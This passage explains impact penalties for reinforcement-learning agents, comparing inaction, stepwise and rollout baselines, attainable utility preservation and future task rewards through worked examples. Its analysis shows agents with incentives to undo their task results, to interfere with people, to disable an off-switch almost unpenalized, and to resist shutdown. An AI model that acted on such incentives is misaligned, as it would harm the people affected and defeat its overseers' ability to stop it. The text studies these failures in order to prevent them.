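where the sum covers the steps that remain after the reward, d(leave) is the deviation if the agent leaves the result in place, d(undo) is the deviation if it reverses the result, and C is everything the agent loses by reversing it. With the charge of 2 points in the Vase world, the left side comes to 15 × 2 = 30. C is zero, because moving is free and the agent keeps its 50 points.

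Offsetting therefore arises when the task is to alter a course of events already under way, the reward comes once, the penalty recurs, and the agent can still move the world back towards the baseline. An agent that keeps working for years after a rescue has much more to gain from offsetting than one with 15 steps left. If collecting the reward ends the episode, as reaching the goal does in the Sushi world, the agent has no steps left for offsetting.

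An agent can have the same incentive when nothing else is moving. Suppose it earns a one-time reward for carrying a box from one shelf to another. The box would have stayed on the first shelf without the agent, so a recurring penalty for its new position gives the agent a reason to carry it back. The starting-state and inaction baselines are identical in a static world, so both create this incentive. They differ when the task is to prevent a loss, because the thing the agent is supposed to save exists in the starting state but would be lost if the agent did nothing.

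Naiff and Goel describe the problem more broadly. An agent may have made a large change before its designer added the penalty, or because the reward at the time outweighed the penalty. Under the inaction baseline, the agent can then lower its penalty by reversing the change as far as possible, even if that does harm. Suppose an agent drained a marsh years ago and people have since built houses on the land. In the do-nothing world, the marsh is still there and the houses aren't. Flooding the land would bring the real world closer to that baseline, but it would now be far worse than leaving the land dry.

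Later designers avoided this baseline partly because it penalizes the agent repeatedly for a single act. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers it more reasonable than the starting state, but chooses the stepwise inaction baseline so that the agent is penalized only once for an action's effects. A baseline that removes every reason to offset also removes the reason for desirable offsetting, such as closing a door that the agent had to open.

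### Penalties that ignore reversible changes

In the Vase world, some deviation measures give the agent no reason to break the vase, even with the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues explain that taking the vase off the belt is reversible. A measure that ignores reversible changes doesn't penalize the rescue, so the agent has nothing to offset.

In a small version with three states, the vase can be on the belt, off the belt or broken. The agent needs one step to move the vase on or off the belt, and a vase on the belt breaks after three more steps. Suppose the agent has rescued the vase, and in the baseline it has already broken. With no discounting, the agent can still reach all three states, including the broken one, since it could put the vase back and wait. In the baseline, only the broken state is reachable. The agent has lost no options compared with the baseline, so a measure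 that counts only losses gives zero.

Discounting changes this because the broken state is now four steps away. With γ = 0.9 it would count as a third lost, and even with γ = 0.99 its reachability is 0.99⁴, or about 0.96. The deviations are:

| Deviation measure | No discounting | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | 0 | 0.039 |
| Relative reachability, losses only | 0 | 0.013 |
| Relative reachability, losses and gains | 0.667 | 0.676 |

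Every entry above zero gives the agent a reason to put the vase back. Even a deviation of 0.013 is enough, because the agent keeps its 50-point reward whatever it does next and loses no points by moving. If putting the vase back lost the agent 1 point, the smallest of these penalties would no longer be enough at β = 1, since it adds up to only about 0.2 over 15 steps. At β = 10 it would add up to about 2, and the agent would break the vase again.

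The measure that counts gains fails for a different reason. It penalizes the agent for each of the two states that the rescue kept reachable and that can no longer be reached in the baseline. Discounting makes almost no difference here.

A penalty that ignores reversible changes would let an agent move all the furniture in a house and leave it there, because the agent could still move everything back. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that a designer who wants to penalize changes like that has to pair the measure with the stepwise inaction baseline instead.

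The escape also depends on the agent never losing the ability to break the vase, which holds in the original Vase world because the belt keeps running. Suppose instead that the belt stops for good after step 10 and nothing else can break a vase. An agent that has left the vase safe can then never reach the state in which it is broken, while the baseline is already in that state. Even the undiscounted, losses-only measure then gives a positive deviation at every remaining step, which the agent can avoid by putting the vase back while the belt is still running.

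### Protecting the result

Another approach is to make the agent lose something when it undoes the task. Krakovna and colleagues suggest in the 2020 paper that the designer reward every state in which the task is complete, instead of paying once for the act that completes it. In the Vase world, the agent could earn 2.5 points for each step at which the vase is off the belt, which still comes to 50 over 20 steps. With a charge of 2 points per step, the totals become:

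- 0 for doing nothing
- 50 − 40 = 10 for saving the vase and leaving it
- 2.5 − 10 = −7.5 for saving the vase on step 1 and putting it back on step 2

The agent now leaves the vase safe. If the penalty rises to 3 points, it doesn't touch the vase, since leaving it safe would give −10. This failure is much better, because the designer can see that the agent is refusing the task and lower β. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a designer can reasonably be expected to describe a finished task, as the suggestion requires, but not to list everything the agent should leave alone.

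However, it protects only what the reward describes. If a designer rewarded the medical agent for each year its patients stay alive, the agent would have a reason to keep them alive. But the lower death rate would still count as a departure from the baseline, and the agent could still correct it by causing other people's deaths. To prevent this, the designer would have to reward the consequences of the cure as well as the cure itself.

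Arbital considers exempting all further consequences of a completed task from the penalty, but concludes that this exempts too much. Its example is an AI tasked with painting all cars pink. People should be free to notice that their cars are pink, so the penalty shouldn't count their surprise. But if the AI paints the cars with self-replicating machines, the exemption also covers whatever the machines do next. To exempt only the acceptable consequences, the designer would have to specify which ones are acceptable, which the impact penalty was meant to avoid.

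Armstrong and Levinstein have a method that makes this distinction without a list. They compare the AI's success with success by luck. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its owners agree to announce a year later whether the advice was good. If the AI is off, a random choice replaces its recommendation and has a one in a thousand chance of being the best. R compares only the worlds in which the owners announce success, with the AI on in one group and off in the other. Getting rich happens in both groups, so it adds nothing to the penalty. Taking over the stock exchange would add a great deal, because people who get rich from a lucky guess don't usually do that.

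The same method could protect the cured patient if patients sometimes recover without treatment. The agent's success would count as normal if its results, including the patient's later life and its effects on other people, resembled those of a lucky recovery. Armstrong and Levinstein want success without the AI to be reasonably likely, so the method is less suitable for curing a disease that nobody survives. Arbital raises a further difficulty for any rule based on what usually follows a completed task. An AI that shuts down a nuclear power plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if a typical shutdown releases some.

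The designer can also change when the do-nothing world begins. In an Alignment Newsletter summary, Flo describes a proposal from a 2020 post by Krakovna that suits tasks with infrequent rewards. The inaction baseline restarts from the current state whenever the agent collects a reward. After the rescue, the do-nothing world begins with the vase off the belt, where it stays safe, so putting it back would now increase the penalty. After a cure, the new baseline includes the patient's recovery and the lower death rate that follows.

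The restart also makes everything else the agent has done so far part of the baseline. If the agent broke a lamp on its way to the vase, the new baseline contains a broken lamp. If it painted the cars with self-replicating machines, the machines keep multiplying in the new do-nothing world, so the agent has no reason to stop them. Restarting the baseline at every step, whether or not the agent has just earned a reward, gives the stepwise inaction baseline.

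## Comparing with skipping only the last action

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the designer compares the world after each action with the world that would have followed a noop in the same state. If the agent acts in state sₜ, the baseline for the next state is

s′ₜ₊₁ = I(sₜ)

The inaction baseline at the same moment is Iᵗ⁺¹(s₀). Both baselines require predicting what happens when the agent does nothing, but the stepwise prediction covers only one step and starts from the state the agent has reached. Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline to stop agents from undoing their tasks, as the agent in the Vase world does.

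In a deterministic world, an agent that takes a noop arrives exactly at I(sₜ), so it isn't penalized for the noop, whatever it did before. The inaction baseline guarantees this only if the agent has done nothing since the start. In the Sushi world, the agent has no reason to touch the dish under either baseline.

*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) also describes a practical advantage of the stepwise baseline. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the present state contains everything that matters for the reward (the Markov property). The stepwise baseline fits this assumption because the agent can compute I(sₜ) from the state it has just left. To compute the inaction baseline, it also has to know how many steps have passed since the start.

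A reader of the post asked why the agent couldn't compare the next state with the present one, without using the noop. Turner replied that this would give the agent a strong reason to avoid shutdown. Being switched off would leave a running agent in a very different state from its present one, so it would receive a large penalty for allowing it. When the comparison includes the noop, the shutdown happens in the baseline too, so the agent receives no penalty for accepting it.

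### The attainable utility penalty

Turner and colleagues built the stepwise baseline into a method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. It uses the Q-value form of the attainable utility penalty, with auxiliary reward functions that needn't have anything to do with the task:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, noop)|

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, treats the other baselines as replacements for the second term, Qᵢ(s, noop).

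The scaling term, which makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, is the total the agent could attain after a noop:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, noop)

The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the task reward and λ does the work of β. The room with two vases provides an example. With γ = 0.9 and the same three reward functions as before, the Q-values for breaking vase A and for a noop are:

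| Auxiliary reward function | Break A | Noop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per step while A is whole | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 1 point per step while B is whole | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 point per step while A is in pieces | 9 | 8.1 | 0.9 |

The penalty is 9.9 and the scaling term is 28.1, so the ratio is about 0.35. With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, breaking the vase subtracts about 0.24 points from the agent's task reward. Multiplying the auxiliary rewards by 100 gives 990/2,810, which is the same ratio.

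This scaling term works only if the auxiliary rewards are positive. Otherwise the designer can divide by the penalty for some mild action. The scaling also limits how large λ can be in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. After the task ends, the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so the penalty for finishing equals the scaling term and the ratio is 1. If the goal is worth 1 point, the agent nets 1 − λ by reaching it, so it never finishes if λ is above 1.

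The agent can learn all these Q-values by trial and error, since it can try a noop like any other action. Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty converges. An agent using this version needs no model of the world, whereas one using the inaction baseline has to predict what would have happened if it had done nothing from the start.

### Paying once

In the Vase world, the agent that compared itself with a history of inaction did best by saving the vase and then breaking it. A stepwise baseline gives a different result under the same simplified penalty of 2 points for every step at which the real world differs from the baseline. The agent loses 2 points when it takes the vase off the belt. On the next step, the baseline starts with the vase already off the belt, where it stays if the agent does nothing, so the agent loses no more points. Putting the vase back differs from doing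 nothing, so the agent would lose another 2 points.

| Baseline | Do nothing | Save the vase and leave it | Save the vase and put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0 | 48 | 46 |

Krakovna and colleagues explain in the 2018 paper that the agent is now penalized once for each transition, at the same time as it receives any reward for it. If the agent then leaves the result in place and does nothing, its deviation is zero at every later step, so undoing the result can't reduce its penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* combines this baseline with a penalty that applies only to changes for the worse.

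However, comparing with skipping only the last action can penalize the agent twice when it makes a change and then undoes it. Suppose the agent moves a chair to get past and then puts it back. If the deviation measure is sensitive to where the chair is, the agent receives a penalty for moving the chair and another for returning it. Under the inaction baseline, returning the chair ends the penalty.

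### Who arranged the world

Turner and colleagues find that the stepwise baseline assumes people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. This assumption matters when people build on the agent's changes. Suppose a delivery robot leaves a crate in a corridor, and the staff decide it's a good place for crates and put up shelves there. Under the inaction baseline, the corridor should be empty, so the crate and the shelves both count as departures. Under the stepwise baseline, they are part of the world the robot finds at its next step, so it would be penalized for pulling the shelves down. Similarly, the houses on the drained marsh in the earlier example would stay dry if the agent did nothing now, so flooding them counts as a change.

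*Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* points out that the state in the inaction baseline doesn't depend on anything the agent does. In the stepwise baseline, the agent's past actions help determine the state it is compared with next. The crate and a broken heirloom both become part of that baseline after one step. This is reasonable for the crate, because the staff could have moved it if they had minded, but less reasonable for the heirloom, which nobody can repair.

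### Effects that arrive late

An agent can use this baseline to avoid penalties for delayed damage. For example, it could put a vase on a conveyor belt and then stand still, and the vase would break two steps later.

| Agent's action | Actual state afterwards | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the vase on the belt | Vase whole, on the belt | Vase whole, off the belt |
| Noop | Vase whole, at the end of the belt | The same |
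| Noop | Vase broken | The same |

When the vase breaks, it breaks in the baseline too. The actual and baseline states differ only immediately after the first action, while the vase is still whole. Even then, undiscounted relative reachability gives a deviation of zero, because the agent could still take the vase off the belt and so reach every state. The agent therefore gets no penalty for breaking the vase.

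Krakovna and colleagues, in the 2020 paper, use the example of a vase dropped from a high-rise building, which is still whole on the next step. Whether a one-step comparison detects this damage depends on the deviation measure. A measure based only on the vase's present condition misses it. A reachability measure should detect it if the agent can't catch the vase, since every state with the vase back on its shelf becomes unreachable as soon as the agent lets go. The belt is harder for reachability measures because a rescue remains possible for a while, and they measure what the agent could still do, even though it may have no reason to do it. Turner and colleagues describe the same weakness in AUP, where the penalty from a one-step comparison is too small when the best policy for an auxiliary function would act at the next step.

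### Inaction rollouts

The usual fix is to look further ahead, using inaction rollouts. An inaction rollout from a state s is the sequence of states that follows if the agent takes only noops from then on: s, I(s), I(I(s)) and so on. The designer compares a rollout from the actual state with one from the stepwise baseline. In the belt example, the vase breaks in the first rollout and stays whole in the second, so the agent is penalized for the breakage when it puts the vase on the belt.

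The agent needs only a partial model of the world for this comparison, because it only has to predict the results of noops. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which is easy to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. If they compare the rollouts nine steps ahead, the agent gets no penalty for a vase that breaks on the tenth step. Naiff and Goel consider choosing a long enough window one of the two main problems with this baseline.

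In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues compare the rollouts at every future step and give less weight to later ones. Let Vₓ(s) be whatever the deviation measure values, such as the reachability of state x. The rollout value is a weighted average of Vₓ along the rollout:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · [Vₓ(s) + γVₓ(I(s)) + γ²Vₓ(I(I(s))) + …]

The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. In a deterministic world, the agent doesn't need to add up the whole series, because the rollout value of a state follows from that of the next:

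RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ)Vₓ(s) + γRVₓ(I(s))

The recursion printed in the paper multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which doesn't agree with the sum. The version here does. To get the deviation, the designer puts RVₓ in place of Vₓ in the original measure. For relative reachability this gives

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s), 0)

In a static world I(s) = s, so RVₓ equals Vₓ and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

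Take γ = 0.9 and let x be the state in which the vase is whole and off the belt. Without discounting of reachability, Vₓ is 1 while the agent can still save the vase and 0 once it has broken. Working backwards along the belt:

- With the vase broken, RVₓ = 0.
- With the vase at the end of the belt, RVₓ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1.
- With the vase just placed on the belt, RVₓ = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19.

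If the agent had left the vase alone, RVₓ would be 1. Putting the vase on the belt reduces it by γ², or 0.81, whereas the one-step comparison showed no loss. A loss that arrives n steps later counts for γⁿ of its full size. The formula has no sharp cut-off, but at γ = 0.9 a breakage 50 steps away counts for only about 0.5% of its full size, so a designer worried about slow damage needs a γ close to 1.

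### The off-switch

Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that shuts down for good unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary reward function gives 1 point for every step at which the agent is on. Their experiments use a discount of γ = 0.996.

They value disabling the switch on the first step at 1/(1 − γ), or 250, because the agent then stays on forever. They value a noop on the first step at γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the second step, and Q-values are calculated as if it would. The penalty for disabling the switch is 250 − 249 = 1. Even that may be too high. If the auxiliary function gives reward for every step at which the agent is on, including the one on which it waits, then the agent is never off in either case and the penalty is 0.

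Scaling nearly eliminates the penalty. The scaling term is 249, so with λ = 0.67 the agent loses 0.67 × 1/249, or about 0.003 points, for making itself impossible to switch off. If reaching its goal is worth 1 point, this penalty is far too small to stop the agent from doing so.

Rollouts compare an agent that disables the switch and then does nothing with an agent that does nothing throughout. The first stays on and has an attainable utility of 250, while the second shuts down and has 0. The penalty is now 250, and with the same scaling term the agent loses about 0.67 points. Krakovna and colleagues' weighted average gives nearly the same penalty. The idle agent's rollout begins with one state worth 250, in which it could still save itself, and continues with states worth nothing. Its rollout value is therefore 0.004 × 250 = 1, so the penalty is 250 − 1 = 249.

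As with the agent that hides from its operators, a measure that counts only losses would charge nothing here, with or without rollouts.

Rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing after its present action, which may be false. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps. In the rollout it can't prepare for its landing, so it may be penalized for a crash it would easily have avoided. They suggest trying other ways of continuing the rollout, such as the agent's current policy. *(In)action rollouts* also notes that the method doesn't require the rollout policy to consist of noops.

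### The open door

The jumping agent is penalized too much, but the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues describes a worse problem, in which the agent is penalized for damage in advance and then has no reason to prevent it. The agent's task is to go from home to a shop, so it has to open the front door. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Once outside, the agent can close the door to protect the vase, or it can go straight to the shop.

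After the agent opens the door, the wind breaks the vase in the rollout where the agent then does nothing, but the vase survives in the rollout where the agent stayed idle at home and the door stayed shut. The agent is therefore penalized for the vase as soon as it opens the door. At the next step, the baseline begins with the door already open. The vase would break if the agent did nothing, so walking away adds no penalty. The penalty for opening the door is the same whether or not the agent later closes it.

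Suppose that reaching the shop is worth 50 points, the penalty for a broken vase is 10 points, and the time spent closing the door subtracts 1 point. For simplicity, we ignore every other difference between the states and assume that the agent under the inaction baseline is penalized for a broken vase once, when it reaches the shop.

| Baseline | Stay at home | Go and leave the door open | Go and close the door |
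|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses only | 0 | 40 | 39 |
| Stepwise with rollouts, losses and gains | 0 | 40 | 29 |
| Inaction | 0 | 40 | 49 |

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent leaves the door open. If the measure also counts gains, the agent loses another 10 points for closing it, because saving the vase now departs from what would happen if the agent did nothing. Under the inaction baseline, the vase stays whole in the baseline outcome, so the agent closes the door to keep it whole.

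A heavier penalty doesn't help. If the penalty for the vase is 60 points, the stepwise agent would score −10 by leaving the door open and −11 by closing it, so it stays at home and gives up a task it could have completed without harm. It won't close the door at any penalty, whereas the agent with the inaction baseline closes it as long as the penalty is more than 1 point.

The rollouts are still useful here. Without them, the agent would receive no penalty for the vase at any stage. If the house had a back door out of the wind, the agent would use it to avoid the penalty for opening the front door. Rollouts can therefore steer the agent towards a safer action, but they give it no reason to clean up once it has taken a risky one.

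### Undoing the means and undoing the result

Closing the door and putting a rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues say the difference is whether the effect is part of the task's objective. The agent opens the door only to get to the shop, and nobody asked for a broken vase or strangers in the house. It takes the vase off the belt because somebody wants the vase whole. Offsetting is desirable when it removes side effects of how the agent did the task, but not when it undoes the result the task was meant to achieve. For example, a surgical robot should close the incision it made but not put the tumour back.

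Neither inaction baseline distinguishes between the two kinds of offsetting. The stepwise baseline starts the comparison afresh at every step, which removes the agent's reason to reverse its task but also its reason to prevent delayed damage that it has already set in motion. The inaction baseline leaves both reasons in place. Vika describes this as a trade-off between penalizing delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. Comparing with the starting state would avoid the trade-off in both examples, because the vase was whole at the start of each, but it would bring interference back.

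Krakovna's preferred answer is to keep the inaction baseline and reward the agent for every state in which the task is complete. Lindner and colleagues make three objections:

- A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent pursue the completed state whatever else it damages.
- Some tasks have no finished state and pay out at various points along the way.
- The agent continues to earn after the task is done, so it has a reason to resist being switched off.

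The third objection applies to any agent that earns reward over time, but this remedy also makes it apply to tasks that would otherwise have ended.

In the same post, Krakovna proposed a baseline that restarts whenever the agent collects a reward. It handles both the door and the rescued vase. The agent earns nothing for opening the door, so the baseline still starts with the door closed, and the agent has a reason to close the door behind it. This works only if the agent is rewarded solely for finishing something. If the designer also gave a small reward for leaving the house, as designers often do for intermediate steps to speed up learning, the baseline would restart with the door open. The designer also has to add inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end, or the penalty would not cover effects delayed past those points.

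Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent plans a fixed number of steps and compares the result with doing nothing over the same period, after which the baseline restarts. The agent then has a reason to undo its actions during that period but not afterwards. They think this may be acceptable because other people are more likely to have built on old changes than on recent ones. But the agent in the Vase world can rescue the vase on the first step and put it back on the second, so any period long enough to cover closing a door also leaves time for this.

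Lindner and colleagues propose separating means from results with a causal graph, a diagram of which events cause which others. The designer finds the event that completes the task and stops the agent from interfering with the events that follow directly from it. The agent may still offset everything else. In the Vase world, the vase's survival follows from the goal of getting it off the belt, so the agent must not undo that. In the house, the vase breaks because the door is open, not because the agent reaches the shop, so the agent may prevent the break. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend this method to tasks without a single goal.

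Even with a single goal, some consequences of success are harmful. If the task is to double a factory's output, twice as many lorries may drive past the school next door. The extra traffic follows from the goal, so the rule would stop the agent from sending the lorries another way.

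## Counting only the options that inaction would have left open

Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that side effects matter because people will probably want the agent to do other things later in the same place. If it breaks a vase while crossing a room, it can't put flowers in that vase the next day. In an interview on AXRP, Krakovna added that side effects wouldn't matter in an environment that nobody needed again.

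Krakovna and colleagues therefore treat the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown and starts from whatever state the first leaves behind. The agent earns a bonus, the future task reward, for being able to do the second task. As the sushi example showed, this bonus alone gives the agent a reason to take a person's food. They remove that reason by filtering out tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing.

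### The reference agent

The filter uses an imaginary second agent, the reference agent. While the real agent works on its task, the reference agent follows the baseline policy from the starting state s₀. At each time step T, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The real agent is in state s_T. The reference agent has followed the baseline policy for T steps and is in state s′_T.
2. The program draws a future task i from a distribution F. The task is to reach a goal state gᵢ, which is worth 1 point.
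3. In a simulation, both agents head for gᵢ by the quickest route. If one arrives first, it waits.
4. Once both have arrived, the simulation returns γⁿ, where n is the number of steps since the future task began. If they aren't both there within a time limit, it returns 0.
5. The program repeats this for several future tasks, averages the results and multiplies the average by β, the weight of future tasks. It also multiplies by 1 − γ, the chance that the current task ends at this step, or by 1 if the task has just ended. The result is the bonus, which it adds to the task reward.
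6. The real agent takes its next action, and the reference agent takes the next action of the baseline policy.

The printed pseudocode counts n from the start of the episode, which doesn't agree with the paper's value formula. The version here does.

The reference agent does nothing during the current task but acts as well as possible in the future task. The calculation therefore compares what the agent can still do with what it could have done if it had waited.

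A NeurIPS referee for the paper by Krakovna and colleagues objected that a designer who had the best policy for every goal would hardly need help with the reward. In the experiments, the designer doesn't supply those policies because the agent learns the values of future tasks as it explores, though this takes more computation. The same referee worried that an agent might never use eggs for breakfast in case it needed them for a cake. Krakovna and colleagues choose the largest β at which the agent still completes its task, so an agent that has to make breakfast will use the eggs.

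Another referee imagined a robot in a museum and thought that the designer would have to include a future task for each statue. Krakovna and colleagues make every state an equally likely goal, which already includes those tasks. Suppose each statue is either whole or broken and the goals cover every combination. Half of the goals then need any given statue whole, so there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that none of ten sampled goals needs it whole. However, the penalty for breaking a statue shrinks as more are broken. Without discounting, the first broken statue rules out half of the goals, the second another quarter and the tenth only about a thousandth. Many of the goals are also absurd, since nobody is likely to want seven particular statues smashed. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning a better distribution from human feedback.

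### The larger of two distances

Let Nᵢ(s) be the number of steps the agent needs to reach goal gᵢ from state s. Since both agents have to arrive, the value of future task i depends on whichever is further away:

Vᵢ(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this formula agrees with the simulated procedure. In their proof, each step brings both agents one step closer to the goal, unless one is already waiting there. The larger distance therefore falls by one, and the value of the current pair of states is γ times the value of the next pair.

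In a deterministic world, the distances are fixed numbers. Because γ is below 1, the larger exponent gives the smaller value, so

Vᵢ(s, s′) = min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

Suppose γ = 0.9, the agent is two steps from a goal, and the reference agent is five steps away. The task's value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, although it would be 0.9², or 0.81, if only the agent's distance counted. Swapping the two distances leaves the value the same. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the value is zero, however close the agent is.

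This bonus is closely related to relative reachability. For a single goal, with the agent n steps away and the reference agent n′ steps away,

min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = γⁿ′ − max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0)

The last term is the loss that relative reachability penalizes. The term before it depends only on the reference agent, so the agent cannot change it at a given step. Krakovna told AXRP that she found the match reassuring, because the original formula had seemed somewhat ad hoc. Rohin, who writes the Alignment Newsletter, was also encouraged that a more principled starting point led to similar results.

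The two methods still differ in how they weight time. Suppose the agent causes a lasting deviation of 0.5, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. An ordinary penalty applied at every step adds up to about 1.7 points if the episode lasts four more steps and 4.4 if it lasts twenty. An agent that has done damage can therefore reduce its penalty by finishing quickly. The weights in the future task reward always add up to 1, so the same deviation reduces the bonus by 0.5 points in both cases.

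### The dish again

In the two-state example, the dish is whole in x₀ and eaten in x₁. With γ = 0.9 and both future tasks equally likely, the unfiltered bonus was higher for keeping the dish from the human (0.855β) than for letting the human eat it (0.45β).

With the filter, the reference agent is in x₁ from the second step onwards and can never get back to x₀. The values become:

| | Agent lets the human eat | Agent keeps the dish whole |
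|---|---|---|
| Value of the task "reach x₀" | min(0, 0) = 0 | min(1, 0) = 0 |
| Value of the task "reach x₁" | min(1, 1) = 1 | min(0.9, 1) = 0.9 |
| Average value | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Bonus per step | 0.05β | 0.045β |
| Total after the first step | 0.45β | 0.405β |

The agent now does better by letting the human eat. In general, the later bonus is γβF(1) for following the baseline policy and γ²βF(1) for staying in x₀, where F(1) is the probability that the future task needs an eaten dish. The bonus for staying is never larger, so with the filter no distribution of future tasks gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

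However, the agent loses only 0.045β by interfering, since it could still let the human eat one step later. At γ = 0.99 the loss shrinks to about 0.005β. A small gain on the current task could therefore make the agent hold on to the dish. If it destroyed the dish, it would lose all the value of future tasks that need the human to have eaten.

### Why no policy beats the baseline

The proof for deterministic worlds starts from the fact that the larger of two numbers is at least as large as either of them:

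max(Nᵢ(s_T), Nᵢ(s′_T)) ≥ Nᵢ(s′_T)

Because γ is below 1, it follows that

γ^max(Nᵢ(s_T), Nᵢ(s′_T)) ≤ γ^Nᵢ(s′_T)

The right-hand side is the value of task i when both agents are in the same state. An agent that follows the baseline policy in a deterministic world is in the same state as the reference agent at every step, so it gets the highest possible value for every goal. Adding these values up over goals and steps gives

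W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀)

for every policy π. By the earlier definition, there is no interference incentive.

The proof gives every step a weight of 1 − γ, so it doesn't cover episodes that end. If the agent can finish the episode before the human eats the dish on the belt, it collects the full bonus for tasks that need the dish. This gives the agent a reason to hurry, but not to touch the dish.

Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out another limit of the definition of interference. It requires the baseline policy to score best when the agent has no task, but it doesn't rank the other policies, and an agent with a task will usually choose one of those. In the restaurant example, the designer needs the route that spares the dish to score higher than the route that takes it, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. Krakovna agreed and had no satisfying answer.

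### When chance plays a part

The proof fails in a random world because following the baseline policy no longer puts the agent in the same state as the reference agent. In the earlier example, a human has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase. Suppose there are two equally likely future tasks, one that needs the vase whole and one that needs it broken, and the agent can break a whole vase in one step. With γ = 0.9, the average values are:

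| Random events | Agent does nothing | Agent locks the human out |
|---|---|---|
| Separate in each run | 0.856 | 0.900 |
| The same in both runs | 0.905 | 0.900 |

If the two runs have independent random events, an idle agent's vase and the reference agent's vase both survive with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If the agent locks the human out, its own vase is certain to survive, so the probability that both survive rises to 0.9.

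If the two runs share their random events, each vase either survives in both or breaks in both. The agent gains nothing by protecting a vase that the reference agent has lost, and the baseline policy scores best again. The proof applies because fixing the random events makes the world deterministic, but a designer can fix them only in a simulation. Krakovna said on AXRP that she didn't find this solution very satisfying.

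### Back to a baseline from the start

In her earlier work, Krakovna had concluded that the stepwise baseline was clearly better, but the open-door example changed her mind. She gives a more serious example, in which an agent drives a car along a straight road. Once the agent has accelerated, the car will run a red light and hit a pedestrian if the agent does nothing. As with the door, the stepwise agent incurs the whole penalty when it accelerates and has no reason to brake afterwards. In a baseline that starts before the journey, the car never moves and the pedestrian lives. Braking brings the world closer to that baseline and offsets the agent's own acceleration, which is why Krakovna and colleagues now accept that an agent sometimes ought to offset the effects of its actions.

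Another reason the future task reward needs a baseline that begins at the initial state is that a stepwise baseline would bring back the incentive to interfere. With a stepwise baseline, the reference agent would start from the state the real agent had just left. If the agent took the dish off the belt, the dish would stay whole for the reference agent too, and tasks that need it would keep earning a bonus, whereas they would earn nothing if the human ate it. A penalty for losses doesn't have this problem, because the dish would be whole in both states or eaten in both, so the penalty would be zero.

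Krakovna pointed out on AXRP that a baseline in which the agent has been idle from the start becomes less relevant the longer the agent works. The filter also gives no value to options that exist only because of the agent. Suppose the agent built a footbridge two years ago. The reference agent has no bridge, so if it can't cross the river without one, tasks on the other side earn no bonus, whether or not the real bridge is still standing. For the same reason, the bonus gives the agent no incentive to keep the rescued vase whole.

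### Protecting the finished task

Krakovna and colleagues leave this protection to the task reward, which they propose giving in every state where the task is complete. Rohin writes in his summary that the reward designer has to specify anything the agent shouldn't offset.

The history of the Vase world gives some support to this division of labour. Krakovna told AXRP that in the first version, the agent moved the vase on and off the belt to collect the reward repeatedly. She prevented this by changing the layout so that the agent couldn't catch up with a vase it had put back. She came to see both the repeated rescues and the later breakage as signs of a badly designed reward. Rewarding the agent for every step at which the vase is intact would remove the incentive for both, as long as the reward exceeded the penalty.

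The size of that payment is the subject of the first objection by Lindner and colleagues, that it may also make the agent accept side effects. Suppose an agent has to keep a field dry during a flood, and the only pump would empty the water into a neighbour's cellar. The dry field departs from the baseline by 4 points of penalty per step, and the flooded cellar adds 0.5. If the designer would rather have a wet field than a flooded cellar, the reward r per step has to satisfy

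4 < r < 4.5

Below 4, the agent wouldn't keep the field dry even with a harmless pump. Above 4.5, it floods the cellar and has a reason to keep the pump running. Raising β moves both limits, so the designer still has to know how large the two effects are.

Many tasks also have no finished state. A courier robot, for example, gets a reward for each parcel it delivers and then goes on to the next. To stop it from taking parcels back, the designer could reward it for every time step that a parcel remains at the right address. But people open their parcels, return them or give them away, so the designer would have to decide when to stop rewarding each delivery. Otherwise, the robot would have a reason to keep the parcels where it left them.

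Lindner and colleagues' remaining objection is that the agent can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown. In the Vase world, with a reward of 2.5 points per step and a penalty of 2, the agent gains a net 0.5 points for every step it keeps running after the rescue. If being switched off ends both the reward and the penalty, the agent does better by staying on. Under the original one-time reward, it would have lost 2 points for each of those steps, so it would have done better to be switched off. The future task reward doesn't remove the new incentive, because an agent loses no bonus by having more options than the reference agent. Breaking the off-switch could reduce the bonus, but only in the same way as breaking any other object.

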